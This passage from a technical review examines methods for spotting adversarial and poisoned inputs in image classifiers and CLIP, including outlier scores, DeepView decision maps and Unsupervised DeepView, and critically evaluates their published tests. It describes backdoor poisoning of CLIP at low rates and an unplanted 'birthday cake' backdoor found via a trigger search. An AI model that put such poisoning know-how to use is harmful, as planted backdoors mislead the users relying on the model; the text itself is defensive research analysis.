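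Huang and colleagues worked in batches to save time, but batching also separates most poisoned pictures from one another, so their results don't conflict with the problem of groups. A poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent means about 230 poisoned pictures in CC3M, and their representations tend to lie together because they share a mark. In a search of the whole collection, the 16 nearest neighbours of one could all be poisoned. But a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 poisoned pictures on average, so a poisoned picture has about an 81 per cent chance of being the only one in its batch.

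They then raised the poisoning rate to see when detection would fail.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures per batch | LID | $k\text{-dist}$ | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.012 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 |
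| 10%, with $k$ = 256 | 205 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 10 per cent, SLOF and DAO failed before $k\text{-dist}$ did, as in the calculation with 16 odd inputs. Raising $k$ to 256, more than the number of poisoned pictures in a batch, made all three work again. At 1 and 5 per cent, however, all three worked with $k = 16$, even though each batch held more than 16 poisoned pictures. $k\text{-dist}$ had a perfect AUC at these rates, so the poisoned pictures were still farther from their 16th neighbours than the clean ones were from theirs. A group larger than $k$ therefore goes undetected only if its members are also packed about as closely as ordinary data.

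LID failed at a much lower poisoning rate. At 1 per cent its AUC was near 0, so ranking the pictures from high to low LID would have put almost all the poisoned ones last. Their LID was lower than that of the clean pictures because other poisoned pictures were now among their neighbours. At the lowest rates, changing $k$ between 16 and 256 had little effect on $k\text{-dist}$, SLOF and DAO but changed LID's results considerably.

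The screening took under 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. The screening time does not include training the CLIP model that supplies the representations, which took about 100 processor-hours.

Even so, a high AUC leaves many false alarms when the targets are this rare. To catch 95 per cent of the poisoned pictures in the first attack, SLOF would also flag 0.25 per cent of the clean ones, or about 5,700 clean pictures for some 220 poisoned ones. False alarms do little harm in this setting. Huang and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained the model again. The attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 0, while accuracy on normal images dropped only from 17.0 to 16.2 per cent. The filter was weaker against some other attacks. One that used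 several marks for several classes still succeeded 15 per cent of the time, down from 74.7 per cent.

Some of the apparent false alarms were real defects in the data. Huang and colleagues looked through the original CC3M pictures with the highest DAO scores and found placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available, as well as 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The cake pictures make up about 0.03 per cent of the collection, which is more than the share an attacker would need.

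To check whether the cakes acted as a backdoor, they searched for an image pattern that would make CLIP match any photograph to the cake caption. The pattern they found worked on 92.4 per cent of ImageNet test photographs with their own model. They repeated the search on a publicly released model trained on CC12M, a larger collection, and found a pattern that worked on 98.9 per cent. As a control, they searched for patterns that would make CLIP match photographs to a great white shark, and these worked on only 45.4 and 13.1 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the search for the cake pattern started from a picture of a cake and the control searches started from random values. The results still support the view that a model can learn a backdoor that nobody planted.

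The poisoned pictures were relatively easy to detect as outliers because CLIP had trained on them and learned to represent their shared mark as a strong feature, which moved them away from the clean pictures. By contrast, a classifier that has never trained on an adversarial example may represent it deep inside an ordinary class, where none of these detectors would find it by distance or density alone.

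## Can a classifier's regions be drawn faithfully in two dimensions?

An outlier score ranks inputs one at a time and doesn't show the region around them. If inputs had only two features, one could plot the data on a plane, run the classifier at every point, and colour the background by its answers. This picture is called a decision map. Images have thousands of features, so a decision map of an image classifier needs a way to place images on the plane and a way to turn points on the plane back into images. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) proposed DeepView, which does both, and Newen and Müller later built Unsupervised DeepView on it.

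### The four steps of DeepView

1. The program projects the data to the plane, which gives each input $x_i$ a position $y_i$.
2. It lays a fine, regular grid over the plane and computes an artificial input for each grid point.
3. The network classifies these artificial inputs.
4. The program colours each grid point by the predicted class. The strength of the colour shows how certain the network is, measured by the entropy of its scores.

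The projection is a modified version of UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data. UMAP first computes how strongly each pair of inputs is connected:

$$v_{i|j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max\big(d(x_i,x_j)^2-\rho_i,\,0\big)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the inputs, $\rho_i$ is the squared distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ adjusts for how crowded the area around $x_i$ is. The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, even in a sparse area. UMAP merges the strengths in the two directions, $a$ and $b$, into $a+b-ab$, so 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.9. It then moves the points in the plane until the strengths computed from their positions match the original ones as closely as possible. Pairs that are far apart all have strengths near 0, so the distance between two separate clusters on the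 page means little.

### A distance that includes the predictions

What the picture shows depends on the distance $d$. With ordinary distances between pixel values, photographs of similar brightness may land together whatever they show. Schulz and colleagues therefore use a discriminative distance, which also counts how much the network's predictions change on the way from one input to the other. They divide the straight line between $x$ and $y$ into $n$ equal steps with end points $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n$ and compute

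$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, d_S(p_{i-1}, p_i).$$

In this formula $f$ gives the list of prediction scores, $d_S$ is the ordinary distance, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ compares two lists of scores, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m$:

$$d_{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

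It is 0 for identical lists and at most 0.83.

Comparing only the two end points would miss anything between them. Suppose the "frog" scores along the line between two frog photographs are 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The end points have the same scores, so their Jensen-Shannon distance is 0. But each of the four steps adds 0.44, for a total of 1.76, so the two frog regions can appear apart on the map. In an artificial example by Schulz and colleagues, two points in the same region were 0.06 apart, while two points of the same class in separate regions were 1.01 apart.

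The exact definition takes the shortest of all possible paths between two images. Using a straight line instead saves time, but it can make a connected region look split. If a frog region is shaped like a horseshoe, for example, the line between its ends crosses another class, even though a path within the region joins them. The points on the line are also blends of two photographs, so the distance depends on how the network classifies images it would not receive in practice.

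On a straight line, the ordinary distances add up to the distance between $x$ and $y$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the discriminative distance is the ordinary one. At $\lambda = 0$, only changes in the predictions count. Neither extreme would work for the four frog-and-bird inputs introduced at the start. At $\lambda = 0$, the X-ray C could land on top of the frog A, because both have a "frog" score of 0.99 and the score may not change anywhere on the line between them. At $\lambda = 1$, the attacked photograph D sits beside its original, because the attack shifted 3,000 pixel values by 0.027 each. That is a distance of 1.5, whereas two images of random pixels would be about 22 apart. The map would place D correctly by its appearance but would not reflect the boundary that D has crossed.

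Schulz and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept the largest one at which the network still mostly assigned neighbours on the map to the same class. This was 0.65 for both their data sets. A value of 0.65 doesn't mean that ordinary distance supplies 65 per cent of the total, since the two parts have different units.

This calculation requires no true labels. The distance uses pixel values and prediction scores, and the choice of $\lambda$ uses the network's predictions.

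### From the plane back to images

No exact inverse of the projection exists, because many different images could share one position on the plane. DeepView approximates one with a weighted average:

$$\pi^{-1}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i(y)/\sigma_i}{\sum_{j} w_j(y)/\sigma_j}\;\theta_i$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a vector with as many entries as an image. The program fits these vectors so that the position of each known image maps back to approximately that image. The weight $w_i(y)$ shrinks as $y$ moves away from $\theta_i$'s point on the plane. A grid point between a frog and a bird therefore produces a mixture of the two.

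Other methods learn the inverse of a projection. In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network, NNInv, to reconstruct data from positions on the plane, whichever projection produced them. They used it, among other things, to colour the plane by how much several classifiers agree. This map needs no true labels, and the places where the classifiers disagree are natural candidates for uncertain regions.

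Nobody knows what the right image would be in the gaps between data points. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) examined the images that several inverse methods produce there. On Fashion-MNIST, two older methods mixed high heels with boots, and one of them mixed shoes with trousers. A doubtful patch at such a place on a map may only reflect the network's uncertainty about a shoe-trouser hybrid that doesn't exist in reality. An analyst should look at the artificial images behind a patch before treating it as an uncertain region.

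### How closely the map matches the network

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on a 20-layer network that classified 91.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and on a smaller network for Fashion-MNIST. They used 70 per cent of the data to build the projection. The table shows how often two answers agreed in each comparison.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer and that of its 5 nearest neighbours on the map | 96.3% | 94.8% |
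| The same, with a map based on ordinary distance | 18.3% | 66.1% |
| Network's answers for an image and for its mapped-back version, images used to fit the inverse | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| The same, images not used to fit the inverse | 83.3% | 95.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a map based on ordinary distance was not much better than guessing among ten classes. The discriminative distance fixed this, but part of the improvement comes from using the same predictions that the test checks. In the last row, which is the most informative, the background class differed from the network's prediction for the real image in about one in six CIFAR-10 images not used to fit the inverse. The disagreement may be worse far from any image, where nobody can measure it.

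All these percentages measure how well the map matches the network's predictions, not the true labels, so a map could score 100 per cent even if the network were wrong about every image.

DeepView is also slow on large data sets, because it needs the distance between every pair of inputs. For 600 Fashion-MNIST images, this took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer. The time grows with the square of the number of images, so 10,000 images would take about seven hours without further shortcuts. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared DeepView with two other kinds of decision map and found that none was consistently best. They advise against DeepView when the data set is large and speed matters, or when the user wants a smooth map.

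### An attacked ship and some poisoned bags

Schulz and colleagues first plotted 300 CIFAR-10 test images and one attacked image, a ship that the network classified as a car. The map showed a small pocket of the "car" colour inside the "ship" area. They picked points in and around the pocket and used the inverse to produce an image for each. Four of these images looked much the same to a person, but the network classified them in turn as ship (100 per cent), car (66 per cent), car (100 per cent) and ship (99 per cent). The pocket is an adversarial region in the sense used here, at least as far as a flat picture can show one.

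The researchers had made the attack themselves and marked it with a large symbol, so the demonstration does not show that an analyst would have found it. The map also coloured each data point by its true class, so the ship stood out against its background. Without labels, the point and the background would have had the same colour, and the only signs of the attack would have been the pocket's small size and odd position. A correctly classified car that resembles a ship could produce a similar pocket.

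In the second demonstration, Schulz and colleagues planted a backdoor like those Huang and colleagues searched for in CLIP. They added a small pattern to some training images of one class and relabelled them as another class. The trained network still classified 90 per cent of the clean test images correctly, so its accuracy gave little reason to suspect a backdoor. They then mapped 600 test images, 20 of which carried the pattern. Part of the "trouser" area lay unexpectedly close to the bags. The images corresponding to that part were bags with a pattern in the top right corner, and the network classified them as trousers with a score of 100 per cent.

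The prediction score alone would not have looked suspicious here, so the map added information. But one image in 30 was poisoned, and a rate of 0.01 per cent can be enough to poison CLIP. At that rate, a random sample of 600 images would contain a poisoned one only about 6 per cent of the time. An analyst would first have to choose images for the map some other way, such as by an outlier score. Schulz and colleagues also did not report how many harmless areas looked equally suspicious.

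### A sheet in a space of thousands of dimensions

A finer grid makes the picture sharper but doesn't cover more of the input space. In DeepView's formula, the artificial image changes smoothly with its position on the plane. A small step to the right changes the image in one way, a small step up changes it in another, and any other small step combines these two changes. The map therefore corresponds to a curved, two-dimensional sheet in the input space, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10.

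Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, tested this on DeepView and two other methods, DBM and SDBM. They began with a dataset small enough to draw in full, which had 100 iris flowers of two species with three measurements each. For six classifiers, they computed the predicted species at every point of a 150 × 150 × 150 grid, then drew the maps as surfaces inside the grid. With all three methods, the map covered only a surface within the three-dimensional space, and each boundary line on it was where that surface cut through the classifier's true boundary. One classifier, a decision tree, assigned one species to two separate regions, but only the DBM map showed two.

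Two patches that are separate on a map may also belong to a single region that connects off the sheet. The map is less likely to show two separate regions as one patch. Because the inverse is continuous, a connected patch on the map is also connected in the input space, though a gap narrower than the grid could go unnoticed.

For data with more dimensions, Wang and Telea counted how many directions it takes to account for 95 per cent of the variation among a point's 120 nearest neighbours. This measure of dimension differs from LID. They applied it to the original data and to the same data after it had been projected onto the plane and mapped back to the original space.

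| Data | Original | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters, 100 dimensions | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Movement data from smartphones | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

DeepView kept more dimensions than the others, but far fewer than the data have. When the measurement was repeated on the artificial inputs behind a grid of 500 × 500 places, DeepView averaged about 2.2, with values of up to 9 close to some data points. With a much finer grid in two areas with high values, these also fell to about 2. A crumpled sheet of paper similarly looks solid from a distance and flat under a magnifying glass.

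Wang and Telea argue that the result was not strictly obvious, because a map of a plane need not give a surface. Some curves fill a whole square, and comparable constructions exist in higher dimensions. Existing inverse projections are too smooth to behave like that, and the measurements confirm it.

The limit matters a great deal for attacks. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has on average 2/3,072 of its squared length within any given plane. If the attack that turns the frog photograph into D had a random direction, only about 0.04 of its length of 1.5 would run along the sheet, and nearly all of it would point away from the sheet. An analyst who maps clean photographs could therefore see solid "frog" colour around this one even though a "bird" region begins a short distance off the sheet. Attack directions aren't random and the sheet isn't flat, so the 0.04 is only a rough guide.

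The pocket around the attacked ship was visible because Schulz and colleagues had included the attacked image in the data, and Wang and Telea found that DeepView's surface bends to connect the data points. DeepView can therefore show the surroundings of an attacked input that is already in the data, but it is a poor tool for finding places where an attack would succeed. The bending also has a drawback, since Wang and Telea's follow-up, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, reports that the closer a surface comes to the data, the less smooth it is.

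### Moving the sheet by hand

Wang, Dennig and colleagues let the user move the sheet. An encoder compresses the information lost in the projection into 16 numbers per input, and a decoder reconstructs an input from these numbers and its position on the plane. Where there is no data, the system interpolates the numbers from those of the known inputs. The user chooses a place on the map and a target image, then uses a slider to move the 16 numbers at that place towards those of the target. The numbers at nearby places move less, so the sheet bulges towards the target without tearing.

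Moving the slider through 50 positions for a single target raised the dimension of the area covered from about 2 to about 3. Wang and colleagues expect more targets to add more dimensions, but earlier estimates of MNIST's dimension range from 13 to 33, and someone has to choose the targets. The moving decision map would suit an analyst who already has a suspicious input and wants to explore what lies between it and a normal one. It is less useful at the start of a search, when nobody knows which targets to choose. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the map on artificial data with three dimensions and six classes, a much simpler test than attacked photographs would be.

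### Grouping inputs without flattening them

Another option is to leave out the background and draw only how the real inputs are connected. In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) do this with what they call a Reeb network. Their program takes the prediction scores of all inputs and a graph that links similar inputs, for example each image to its nearest neighbours by representation. It first smooths the scores over the graph by repeatedly mixing each input's scores with the average of its neighbours' scores.

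The program then repeatedly splits the inputs into groups. For each group, it finds the class whose score varies most and cuts the range of that score in half, with a slight overlap. If the "frog" scores run from 0.2 to 1, the cut is at 0.6, and with an overlap of 10 per cent the lower half extends to 0.64, so an input with a score of 0.62 goes into both halves. Within each half, inputs that the graph doesn't connect become separate groups. The program stops splitting a group when it is small enough or its scores hardly vary.

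The program draws each final group as a node, shown as a small pie chart of the predicted classes. It links two nodes if they share an input, which is why the groups were made to overlap. It also merges very small groups with a neighbouring group and adds a few links to join isolated pieces. The drawing is still two-dimensional, but the groups and links do not depend on where the nodes are placed. A node with several colours, or a link between nodes of different colours, marks a place where similar inputs get different predictions.

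Liu and colleagues used this method to examine a network that sorts Amazon products into categories. Mixed nodes showed that "Routers" overlapped with "Networking Products". Because a router is a networking product, the problem lay in the categories, and a better network could not have solved it. In Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, they found a group of cars officially labelled "cassette player". The method is also fast. Comparing two networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs took 7.24 hours, about as long as DeepView would need to compute the distances among 10,000 images, although the two calculations ran on different computers.

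Drawing the network requires no true labels, but Liu and colleagues add an error estimate that needs them. They spread the known classes of the training inputs along the links. If the classes that reach an input are 80 per cent "bird" and 20 per cent "frog" and the classifier answered "frog", the estimated error is 0.8. They describe this as working without ground truth, which is true only of the new inputs. On 1,000 artificial points in a three-class spiral, the estimate separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for one minus the prediction score. On chest X-rays, the AUC for finding incorrect diagnoses in the data was 0.75.

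Attacks are rare, which is a problem here too. The recommended settings merge any group of five or fewer inputs into a neighbouring one, so a single attacked image would appear as a thin slice of a larger pie. Smoothing would obscure it further by pulling its scores towards those of its neighbours. If D has a "bird" score of 0.97 and all its neighbours in the graph are frogs with a "bird" score of 0.01, one round of smoothing at the usual setting lowers D's score to 0.49.

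The choice of graph may matter more than either setting. If the links come from the attacked network's own representations, D's neighbours may well be birds, and its position would then look normal. Links from another source, such as a second network or the purchase records that Liu and colleagues used for the Amazon products, could still connect D to the frogs and reveal the mismatch.

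## How does Unsupervised DeepView mark uncertain regions, and what did its tests show?

DeepView colours its map by predicted class, so an analyst without labels has to find suspicious regions by eye. Unsupervised DeepView replaces the classes with two categories, certain and uncertain, and uses an outlier detector to identify the uncertain inputs. Newen and Müller presented it at the 2022 IEEE International Conference on Knowledge Graph.

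### A score made of two parts

Newen and Müller call the quantity they want to estimate unsupervised quantifiable uncertainty, or UQU:

$$\text{UQU}(x) = p_{\text{adv}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{adv}}(x)$ is the likelihood that $x$ is an adversarial example, and $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ is the likelihood that $x$ is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Being out-of-distribution would suggest that $x$ is misclassified.

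Computing either term requires labels, so Unsupervised DeepView uses a substitute for each. For $p_{\text{adv}}$ it uses an unusual LID, because Ma and colleagues had found that attacks raise LID. For $p_{\text{model}}$ it uses the model's certainty about its prediction. With labels, Newen and Müller would define $p_{\text{adv}}$ as the probability that the classifier is wrong given that it is highly certain, so the term covers every confident error, whether or not anyone attacked the input.

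Suppose we rescale LID to run from 0 to 1 and set $p_{\text{model}}$ to one minus the maximum score. The table shows the resulting values for the four frog-and-bird inputs and for a fifth input, a blurred photograph that an attacker has altered. The LID values are invented for illustration.

| Input | Rescaled LID | One minus maximum score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary frog | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
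| B, between the classes | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| C, X-ray of a hand | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| D, attacked frog | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| E, blurred and attacked | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.38 |

UQU is a score that can rank inputs, but its size has no meaning beyond that. It can't be a probability, because the sum for E exceeds 1. Even if both terms were probabilities, adding them would double-count inputs that are both attacked and out-of-distribution. There is also no evidence that 90 per cent of inputs with a rescaled LID of 0.9 are attacks.

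X-ray C is the clearest out-of-distribution input in the table, but the network is confident about it, so its stand-in for $p_{\text{model}}$ is only 0.01. The method can detect C only through its LID, which is supposed to indicate attacks. The two terms therefore don't separate the two causes they are meant to indicate.

Newen (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning*, her doctoral thesis, replaced the sum with a single outlier score:

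$$\text{UQU}(x) = \text{score}_{\text{HDBSCAN}}\Big(\text{UMAP}\big([x, \widehat{\text{LID}}(x)],\ \max_k p_k(x)\big)\Big)$$

The square brackets mean that the LID is appended to the pixel values of $x$ as one more number. The result lies between 0 and 1, but Newen notes that the LID part is not a formal likelihood and only correlates with attacks. This version is closer to what the program does, since no step in the 2022 algorithm adds two likelihoods.

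### From LID to a coloured map

The algorithm has five steps:

1. The program estimates the LID of every data point. It uses the 20 nearest neighbours in a minibatch of 100, as Ma and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.
2. UMAP places the points on a plane, using the data, the prediction scores and the LIDs together.
3. The program lays a fine grid over the plane and maps the grid points back to the input space, as in DeepView.
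4. HDBSCAN searches for outliers and divides the points into certain and uncertain ones.
5. The program colours the map by the outlier scores. Dark blue areas are certain and pale ones uncertain, and the analyst can click on a point to see the original image.

The second step depends on how the program combines the three kinds of number. In the 2022 description, it joins them end to end. Two CIFAR-10 images of random pixels are about 22 apart, so their squared distance is about 500. A difference in LID between 1.7 and 10.5 would add 77 to that squared distance, but a difference in maximum score between 0.99 and 0.52 would add only 0.22. The prediction scores would therefore have almost no effect on the map without rescaling, which Newen and Müller don't mention. The thesis version avoids this problem by giving UMAP the maximum score separately, as a target, so that inputs with similar scores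 tend to land near each other.

UMAP may also hide some of the outliers that HDBSCAN is meant to find. UMAP connects an image 10 units from all the others to its nearest neighbour as strongly as it does an image in a crowded area, and it tends to place both close to their neighbours. HDBSCAN then clusters the images by these new positions, where much of the original gap may be gone.

The paper uses two different criteria for an uncertain area. One is that its LID differs considerably from that of its neighbours, and the other, given in the fourth step, is that its mean LID is high. A large area where every point has a high LID would be uncertain by the second criterion but could pass as normal by the first. Newen and Müller also don't give the minimum cluster size, on which HDBSCAN's results depend, or the outlier score at which a point becomes uncertain.

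It is also unclear how much the background colours between the data points are based on measurements. DeepView needs only the network's output for the artificial image generated for each grid point, but an outlier score for that image would require its LID and its position relative to the real data as well. The paper doesn't explain how the program obtains these.

According to Newen, LID, UMAP and HDBSCAN need to run only once beforehand, and Unsupervised DeepView's running times in preliminary experiments were very similar to DeepView's. The method is therefore about as slow as DeepView on large data sets.

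### What the score and the LID contribute

The two signals, prediction score and LID, are meant to detect different failures. A low score suggests an uncertain prediction, as with photograph B. A high score with an unusual LID suggests a confident error, as with the attacked frog D, which looks safe by its score alone. An input with a high score and an ordinary LID counts as certain.

HDBSCAN looks for inputs whose combination of values is rare, rather than applying these rules one at a time. This works only if the classifier is good. If a classifier were uncertain about 30 per cent of its inputs, those inputs could form a large, dense group, and HDBSCAN would treat them as ordinary. A poor classifier might then appear more certain than a good one with a few scattered uncertain inputs. Newen and Müller's case against ordinary clustering also assumes that the classifier is good.

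The program misses confident errors with an ordinary LID, so detection depends heavily on where it measures LID. The paper is unclear about whether it uses pixel values or a layer's activations, so anyone reproducing the method would have to guess. The formula in the thesis appends the LID to the pixel values and doesn't include a layer, which suggests pixels. That would be an unfortunate choice, because LID measured at the input hardly revealed the Carlini and Wagner attack in the CIFAR-10 tests by Ma and colleagues.

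### The flagged frog, car and planes

Newen and Müller tested the method on two image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, they used the 20-layer residual network from the DeepView experiments. Residual networks have shortcuts that let information skip some layers. For Fashion-MNIST, they trained a network based on ResNet-50, a larger residual network, with some additional convolutions and a linear layer.

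The paper compares its result with the original DeepView by marking the flagged CIFAR-10 points on a DeepView map that shows the true classes, which the algorithm had not seen. One flagged point, a frog misclassified as a bird, appeared as an isolated dot near another cluster. Two others, a misclassified car and a misclassified plane, were almost hidden at the edge of the truck cluster. The method also flagged a plane that the network had classified correctly. The text attributes this flag to the model's low certainty, but according to the caption, the plane had low uncertainty values, which would make the flag a false alarm. The paper acknowledges that the method did not flag some other uncertain points on the map.

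Finding the car and the plane is useful, because an analyst looking at the map could easily have missed them among the trucks. The frog is harder to interpret. Newen and Müller call it an adversarial example, but they name no attack algorithm and count confident misclassifications as adversarial, so nobody may have attacked the image. They also don't say how many attacked images the data contained. The test therefore can't show how well the method detects deliberate attacks, or whether it works better against some attacks than others.

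Over ten runs, the precision was 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 8.3 per cent of the normal test images, so flagging those images at random would give a precision of about 0.083. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the method found errors far more reliably than chance.

### What a precision of 0.98 leaves open

Precision depends on what counts as a correct flag. In one place Newen and Müller say the flagged points are misclassifications or adversarial examples, and in another they add points whose predictions are merely uncertain. The correctly classified plane counts as a success only under the wider definition. Under that definition, a program that flagged the lowest prediction scores could reach a precision of 1 without using LID, UMAP or HDBSCAN. The published figures would be much stronger evidence if they counted only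 wrong answers.

The paper also does not report how many points were flagged. One false alarm among 37 flagged points across the ten runs would give a precision of 0.973, and one among 62 would give 0.984, so the results could come from about four to six flags per run or from hundreds. The paper also does not report how much the runs differed, and large differences would be likely if few points were flagged.

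The paper does not report recall. Suppose a sample of 600 images contains 50 errors and the method flags five of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.1, and the other 45 errors lie in areas the map shows as certain. This could mislead an analyst who assumes the classifier is reliable in the dark areas.

Newen and Müller compared their method only with a version of itself that left out the LIDs, and they show the result as a picture without a precision figure. Without the LIDs, the flags often fell on the centres of class clusters, whether or not the points there were uncertain. They take this as a sign that LID helps to compensate for the missing labels. The tests don't show whether the full procedure is worth the effort, because they include no comparison with simpler methods such as the maximum score, the LID alone, or an outlier detector like $k\text{-dist}$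 applied to the representations.

The picture supports the claim that LID changes which points the method flags, but it is weak evidence that LID generally improves the result. It shows only one case, and UMAP starts from random choices, so it can arrange the same data differently each time. Flags at the centre of a cluster are also odd, because HDBSCAN's outlier score is normally lowest where points are densest. One possible explanation is that HDBSCAN was run on a different arrangement of the points from DeepView's own, which the picture shows. A point in the middle of a class on DeepView's map may have been at the edge of a group there.

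All these tests, including the precision figures, also concern individual points. Unsupervised DeepView is meant to show uncertain regions, but nobody measured whether the network was less reliable in the pale parts of the background than in the dark ones. Schulz and colleagues at least tested DeepView's background on held-out images.

### The authors' answers to some objections

Newen and Müller state that the method does not find every uncertainty. They describe its purpose as showing where predictions become uncertain and where the classifier performs well. High precision with low recall can be good enough for choosing which images to inspect first, since few inspections would be wasted. The missed errors matter more when deciding whether a classifier is safe to use, and Newen and Müller emphasise this second use when they say that a user should be able to choose the more reliable of two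 models.

They see no need to distinguish attacks from other confident errors, because both are dangerous. But a high precision could then come entirely from ordinary mistakes, so it does not support the claim that the map shows how vulnerable a model is to attack.

Newen and Müller also respond to Lu and colleagues' criticisms of LID. One criticism concerned transfer, and they answer that LID need not work across models because their map describes a single model. But Lu and colleagues' experiment transferred the attack between networks, not the detector. The owner of a single model can also face attack images made with another network, so the reply leaves this problem unsolved.

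The other criticism was that LID detects fewer attacks as the attacker raises the confidence setting. Newen and Müller answer that their method also uses the prediction scores. These would help catch low-confidence errors, but a high-confidence attack is designed to produce a high score for the wrong class, so the scores are least useful against the attacks LID is most likely to miss. The combination might still do better than LID alone, but the paper doesn't test it on high-confidence attacks.

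Newen and Müller say the method can be applied to any unsupervised model that provides uncertainties, though both of their tests used supervised classifiers. In her thesis, Newen narrows this claim and calls the need for confidence scores a key limitation. A standard autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, has no such scores, and she sees no intuitive way to apply the method to one. Some autoencoders do estimate their own uncertainty, and she suggests that formal guarantees about an autoencoder's behaviour might one day serve as another input.

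### Later work by the same group

The thesis repeats the two precision figures from 2022 but adds no recall figures, baseline comparison or larger ablation. No independent group appears to have published a replication. Newen also developed an attack that targets a network's confidence score to evade detectors that rely on it. Against such an attack, Unsupervised DeepView would have to depend mostly on LID.

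Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) studied the map's readers in the method's main follow-up, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. They asked 196 people to judge classifiers of handwritten digits. Ninety-six participants saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw maps from Unsupervised DeepView with examples of certain and uncertain images.

The second group compared two networks with the same stated accuracy. One had few uncertain points, and those shown were badly written digits. The other had many uncertain points, and its labels made less sense, with clearly written digits marked uncertain. Participants rated their trust from 1 (most) to 6 (least), giving the first network an average of 2.9 and the second 3.5. The difference, about half a standard deviation, was statistically significant.

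Newen and colleagues conclude that the map supports trust calibration, which means matching people's trust to how reliable a system is. They had some reason to consider the less trusted network worse, because they had trained it without regularisation, a technique that usually helps networks cope with new data. But the participants had read that a darker map means a more certain network, and the result shows that people can follow this instruction. The researchers never compared the flagged points with the networks' actual errors, so the result doesn't show that the map is right.

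People who saw the map were no more satisfied with the explanation than people who saw only the accuracy figures, and both groups trusted the explanation about equally. The map group mistrusted the explanation slightly more, averaging 4.05 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean more mistrust. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the 0.05 threshold they had set.

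They also asked what participants had based their judgement on. Of the 85 who answered, 36 named the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 named the example images and their labels. The coloured background caused the most confusion. The study's instructions described white areas as places with too little data for a conclusion, but the 2022 paper describes whiter areas as particularly uncertain. Newen and colleagues recommend simpler colours and no more information than a reader needs. But removing the background altogether would leave only the flagged points, so the analyst would have to guess where an uncertain region begins and ends.

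## What goes wrong when some classes are much rarer than others?

Newen and Müller blame the failure of ordinary clustering on imbalance, meaning that reliable inputs far outnumber unreliable ones, such as attacked images. This differs from class imbalance, in which some classes have far more examples than others, and either can occur without the other. But a valid member of a rare class has few others like it, just as an attacked image does, so a search for uncommon points can flag both.

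Researchers call a data set long-tailed if a few large "head" classes hold most of the examples and the small "tail" classes share the rest. Medical data are often like this. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses skin-lesion images, including 4,693 examples of the most common lesion and 80 of the rarest.

Whether a member of a rare class is an outlier depends on what the classifier is for. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mention a medical study that treated every rare class as an outlier to detect. Their own classifiers are supposed to recognise rare classes too, so flagging a valid member of a rare class as an outlier is a false alarm.

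### How unequal classes shift the scores

Suppose a network trains on 10,000 frog photographs and 20 bird photographs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a photograph $x$ shows class $k$ is proportional to $p(x \mid k)\,\pi_k$. Here $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training data, and $p(x \mid k)$ measures how common photographs like $x$ are within the class. A network that fits its training data well therefore has logits of the form

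$$z_k(x) = \ln p(x \mid k) + \ln \pi_k + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. Since ln 500 = 6.2, the term $\ln \pi_k$ gives "frog" a lead of 6.2 over "bird" before the content of the photograph counts at all. The table shows the effect on three photographs of birds.

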